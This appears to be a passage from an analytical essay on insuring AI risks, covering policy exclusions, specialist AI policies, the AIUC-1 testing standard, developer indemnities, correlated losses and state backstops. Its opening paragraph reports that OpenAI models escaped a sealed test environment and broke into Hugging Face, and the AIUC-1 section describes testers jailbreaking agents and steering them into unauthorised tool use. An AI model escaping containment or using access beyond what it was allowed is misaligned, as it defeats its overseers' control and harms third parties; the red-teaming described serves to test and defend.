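Insurers may next exclude AI agents. Verisk confirmed on July 10 that ISO was drafting exclusions for them. On July 21 OpenAI acknowledged that during a hacking test its models had escaped a sealed environment and broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Hugging Face had no contract with OpenAI, so it had no indemnity to rely on. A review of the incident, written with input from about 700 security chiefs, advised companies to check how their policies define "user". A policy that defines the word as an employee or contractor may not cover what a rogue agent does.

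CSIS also reproduces a chart, adapted from work by the broker Aon, that shows how eight types of business insurance treat 14 kinds of AI risk. It marks 90 of the 112 combinations "Excluded". That count overstates the gap in cover, because a company needs only one policy that covers each risk, and some policies aren't expected to cover certain risks, such as an employment policy paying for a data breach. But the chart does show that some AI risks aren't covered by any of the eight types.

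### The insurers' reasons

Insurers say they can't tell what AI risks they would be covering. In a 2025 survey of 144 people in the Lloyd's market, the organisers warned that the answers mostly reflected opinions, because insurers collect little data on how their customers use AI. The reinsurance broker Lockton Re wrote in February 2026 that general liability insurers do not currently model, underwrite or price AI risks.

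The Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, assessed generative AI against nine standard criteria for an insurable risk and found that it failed three outright. Two of the three concern the size of the largest possible loss and how little the insurer knows about what the customer is doing. CSIS describes the third once as the frequency of losses and once as their average size. Insurers lack good data on both.

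To show how widely losses vary, CSIS lists 812 Canadian dollars for Air Canada's chatbot, $25m that the engineering firm Arup lost to a deepfake of its executives, a $110m defamation claim against Google and a $1.5bn copyright settlement by Anthropic. These events differ in kind, since criminals used AI against Arup, and the Google figure is the amount claimed, not a court award. Sorting the losses by type would make the range less alarming to an insurer, but would leave very few examples of each type.

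These are reasons not to sell cheap, unconditional cover, which is what silent cover was. An insurer that never asked about chatbots charged careless and careful garden centres the same premium. An exclusion gives the garden centre a reason to avoid losses, since it would have to bear them itself, but it also costs other people money.

### What an exclusion does to a customer indemnity

Suppose the neighbour wins $2m, and the court orders the garden centre and the developer to pay $1m each. The garden centre has indemnified the developer and has $200,000 of its own. A standard general liability policy usually covers a promise to pay another company's damages for injury, so without the new exclusion, the garden centre's insurer would pay both shares. The table ignores legal fees.

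| | Ordinary policy | Policy with CG 40 47 |
|---|---|---|
| Insurer pays | $2m | $0 |
| Garden centre pays | $0 | $200,000 |
| Developer pays | $0 | $900,000 |
| Neighbour receives | $2m | $1.1m |

In the right-hand column, the garden centre owes $1m to the neighbour and $1m to the developer and pays each $100,000. The insurer saves $2m, of which the neighbour and the developer each bear $900,000 and the garden centre bears $200,000, which is everything it has. If the law let the neighbour collect the whole award from either company, the neighbour would get the full $2m and the developer would bear $1.8m.

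The exclusion has made the customer indemnity nearly worthless, so the developer now has a financial reason to improve its model, which it lacked while somebody else's insurer was paying. The result is close to the residual liability that Hay and Spier recommend. But this incentive exists only when victims sue the developer and win, and the exclusion has no such effect when the customer is a bank or an airline that can pay without insurance. A large developer might respond by requiring its customers to buy AI cover, as many companies already require of their suppliers.

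### The specialist policies

A few insurers sell that cover. CSIS describes the main products.

| Insurer | What it covers | Limit, where known |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) | AI agents | $50m per customer |
| Armilla | Underperformance, invented or inaccurate answers, regulatory violations | $25m per customer |
| Munich Re (aiSure) | A model that falls below an agreed level of accuracy | |
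| Testudo | Lawsuits over generative AI, for medium and large companies | |
| AXA XL | Data poisoning, infringement of usage rights, breaches of the EU's AI Act | |

Munich Re's product is the oldest, on sale since 2018, and works like a warranty backed by an insurer. If the insurer and the customer agree that a tool will read 95 per cent of invoices correctly and it reads only 90 per cent correctly, the policy pays. This is useful to deployers because AI vendors rarely warrant that their products work as documented. It does not address misuse, because the furniture shop's chatbot has not underperformed when it writes a convincing fake refund notice for a stranger who asks for one.

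Armilla's list also concerns failures of an AI system rather than deliberate misuse of it. Testudo's policy applies when somebody sues, whether or not the model made a mistake, so it looks the most likely of these to cover the teacher's claim, subject to its exclusions. But Testudo targets companies larger than the shop. AXA XL's extension is for companies that develop or deploy their own generative models, and it leaves out those that use a service such as ChatGPT, as most deployers do.

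Other insurers have added AI cover to ordinary products. CFC wrote it explicitly into seven of its lines in June 2026, and Beazley's underwriters ask applicants structured questions about how they manage AI.

CSIS names ElevenLabs as an AIUC customer. ElevenLabs makes synthetic voices, which fraudsters can use, so it is a more interesting risk than a company whose software reads invoices. How any of these insurers would treat a claim over misuse is mostly untested. In October, Doyle spoke of "very limited claim activity to date" on AI. There is also little public information about prices. In the Geneva Association's survey of 600 people who buy insurance for companies, more than two-thirds said they would pay at least 10 per cent more for explicit generative AI cover, but this shows what buyers say they would accept rather than what insurers charge, and people tend to overstate in surveys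 what they would pay.

### AIUC-1

AIUC ties its insurance to AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents that it launched in 2025. The standard covers data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and harm to society. An outside auditor checks the controls of the company seeking certification. Testers also try to jailbreak the agent, get harmful or false answers from it, and make it use its tools in ways its owner never allowed. The company must repeat the tests at least every three months and renew its certificate each year.

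This is closer to a conditional indemnity for misuse than anything in the developers' own terms. Microsoft's safeguards only have to prevent copying, whereas a tester working to AIUC-1 looks for harmful output generally. Quarterly testing also catches some changes that a yearly questionnaire would miss, and the tester checks directly whether the filter works rather than relying on the chief executive's answer.

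A certificate for the deployer's AI agent gives little information about precautions taken outside the agent, such as phoning a supplier before changing its bank details. AIUC also wrote the standard, sells the cover and gains from every company that signs up, so it has some reason to keep the tests easy enough to pass. An insurer that pays the claims has a reason to keep the tests strict. When an insurance agent like Armilla designs and sells policies while Lloyd's syndicates provide the money, these two interests are partly split between companies.

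AIUC argued in a July 2026 report, written with researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI, that more than 90 per cent of insurers' exposure to AI agents came from silent cover that nobody had priced. AIUC has a commercial interest in insuring that exposure, but its claim is consistent with Lockton Re's account.

### What stands behind the developers

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26 before selling shares to the public, gives the most detailed public account of a developer's insurance position. Anthropic warned investors that its insurance "may not provide sufficient coverage" for AI incidents, as quoted in Zeballos-Roig's *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* (2026). It added that one insurer, or even the whole industry, might lack the capacity or expertise to cover the harm from a catastrophe, according to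 EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026).

Anthropic also acknowledged that its safeguards might fail to prevent misuse, and that such a failure would hurt the company. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counted 93 pages of such risks. The length proves little, because companies list every risk they can think of in these documents, partly to protect themselves from shareholders' lawsuits. But they don't normally warn about the limits of the entire insurance industry.

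The filing also discloses uncapped indemnities, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026). This matches section L.3 of Anthropic's commercial terms, which sets no limit on its copyright indemnity for customers. Anthropic can pay such claims now. It had $131bn on hand, about 87 times its largest copyright settlement, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). But Mowshowitz also puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800bn, so deployers cannot be sure the money will still be there in five years.

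That $1.5bn settlement ended a lawsuit by authors whose books Anthropic had taken from pirate libraries. The liability was Anthropic's own and did not arise from an indemnity. Sellers reports that insurance did not cover the full amount. *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026) reports that Anthropic made a first payment of $450m on August 19, 2026, and owes the second by September 25, 2027.

OpenAI has up to $300m of cover for new AI risks, arranged by Aon, according to an October 2025 Financial Times report cited by CSIS. That would have paid for a fifth of Anthropic's settlement. All the sources in the press report *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms* agreed that OpenAI's cover fell far short of its potential losses.

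Both companies have reportedly considered setting up a captive, an insurer that covers only its owners. CSIS calls this a partition of the balance sheet, which seems fair, because a captive sets money aside for claims without transferring the loss to an outsider. No outsider therefore has a reason to check whether the fraud filter works, unless the captive passes some of the risk to a reinsurer, which might check.

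The shortage of insurance matters less for an indemnity when the developer can pay claims itself. OpenAI and Anthropic can pay out of cash if a furniture shop using their models is sued for copyright infringement. A start-up that trains its own model and copies their contract terms may not be able to, so its customers have reason to ask about its insurance. No company has enough insurance to cover most of the losses from a $100bn disaster.

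### Could insurers make developers safer?

Kvist, Dattani and Wang, the founders of AIUC, argue in *Underwriting Superintelligence* (2025) that insurers want to know what prevents accidents because they pay for them. In their account, insurers turn what they learn into standards, auditors check whether companies meet them, and companies that do pay less for insurance. CSIS gives two older examples. Fire insurance underwriters founded the National Fire Protection Association in 1896, and its codes became the basis of American fire law. Car insurers funded the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, founded in 1959, and its crash-test ratings have influenced car design for decades.

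In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), Cristian Trout argued for compulsory insurance based on the system for nuclear power. The developer of an advanced model would be solely liable for a catastrophe, up to a limit and without proof of fault, and would have to insure that liability. Trout expects insurers to respond by modelling how disasters happen, monitoring developers and even lobbying for stricter rules. Sole liability would prevent contracts from shifting the loss to deployers, provided the law also barred developers from recovering it through customer indemnities. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, has also called for compulsory insurance based on the nuclear system.

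Cyber insurers' record gives reason for doubt, since they mostly tightened their demands only after heavy losses. AI adds three difficulties of its own.

Insurers have few AI claims to learn from, whereas fire underwriters had seen thousands of buildings burn before they wrote a safety code. AIUC can test an AI agent for weaknesses, but with so few claims it can't tell which weaknesses lead to losses.

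The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re concluded in June 2026 that insurers could not properly evaluate the most advanced models, because developers restrict access to some of them and public tests have become too easy. Insurers were left to "price uncertainty rather than risk". The models also change quickly, and a developer might replace the one underneath a deployer's product several times during a policy's usual one-year term.

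The most serious difficulty for insurers is that many losses could come at once. Kevin Kalinich of Aon told the Financial Times that insurers can't afford a single mistake by an AI provider that leads to 1,000 or 10,000 losses. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 deployers, each with a 1 per cent chance a year of a $1m claim. It expects to pay $10m a year. If the claims are independent, there will be more than 20 of them in fewer than one year in 500, so $20m is nearly always enough to cover them. If they all come from one jailbreak in one model, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1bn in the other. Its average payout is still $10m a year, but it needs $1bn in reserve. If investors want an extra 10 per cent a year for putting that money at risk, the insurer must charge about $110m, or $110,000 per deployer, compared with a little over $10,000 if the claims were independent.

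Insurers can reduce their exposure by lowering their limits. If an insurer promised each of 1,000 deployers only $50,000 for a jailbreak that hits many customers at once, its worst year would cost $50m, and the deployers would carry the rest of the losses. An insurer could also cover the developer instead, since only the developer can fix the model, and one fix would prevent all 1,000 losses. Insurers of deployers have little power over the developer, because its liability cap applies to them too.

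### The state as a backstop

Governments have stepped in before when losses were too large and too closely linked for private insurers to cover. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the American government agreed to indemnify nuclear operators because they could not get private insurance at a price they could afford. Congress has extended the act to 2065. Britain set up Pool Re in 1993 after two IRA bombs in London led reinsurers to stop covering terrorism. The United States created a similar programme in 2002 after the September 11 attacks.

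CSIS wants Congress to prepare a layered backstop for AI and phase it in. Insurers would cover losses up to an agreed industry total, and the government would pay above that once it had certified an event as a catastrophe. CSIS also explains why the nuclear law would be hard to copy. One regulator supervises all of the roughly one hundred commercial reactors, and an accident happens in one place. A faulty AI model could cause losses at thousands of businesses in dozens of industries, and somebody would have to decide which losses belonged to the same event.

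A backstop also doesn't make anyone more careful by itself. In the earlier example of a possible $100bn disaster, a developer able to pay $1bn took only $100,000 of the $10m yearly expected loss into account. If the government promised to pay the other $99bn without charging for it, victims would be much better off, but the developer would behave as before.

Trout's *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) proposes requiring developers to buy an indemnity from the government at a fee that reflects their risk. For example, if a developer halved the chance of disaster, its fee would fall from $10m a year to $5m, so a safeguard that cost $3m would pay for itself. The government would estimate the risk by surveying experts, including those at the developers, with a scoring method meant to reward honest answers. These estimates are the weak point of the proposal, because there is no record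 of such disasters to check them against, and an estimate that is wrong by a factor of ten makes the fee wrong by the same factor. Even so, a rough fee would give developers more reason to be careful than a free indemnity.

China, by contrast, is promoting AI insurance to speed up adoption. In March 2026, four government bodies issued guidelines that name AI as a priority for specialised insurance and call for risk reserves to support it, with three regions as pilots. The state-controlled insurer PICC already sells cover for claims that AI-generated content infringes intellectual property or harms someone's image or reputation.

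CSIS's cheapest proposal is a national database of AI incidents, modelled on the system that American pilots use to report near misses. CSIS thinks its other recommendations depend on this one, because insurers can't set a price without knowing how often incidents happen and how much they cost. Deployers would be the best source of information on frauds like the one against the teacher, but they have a strong reason not to report them, since a written report could help a victim sue. Pilots get some protection from penalties when they report their own mistakes, and deployers would probably want something similar before they reported such frauds to a public database.
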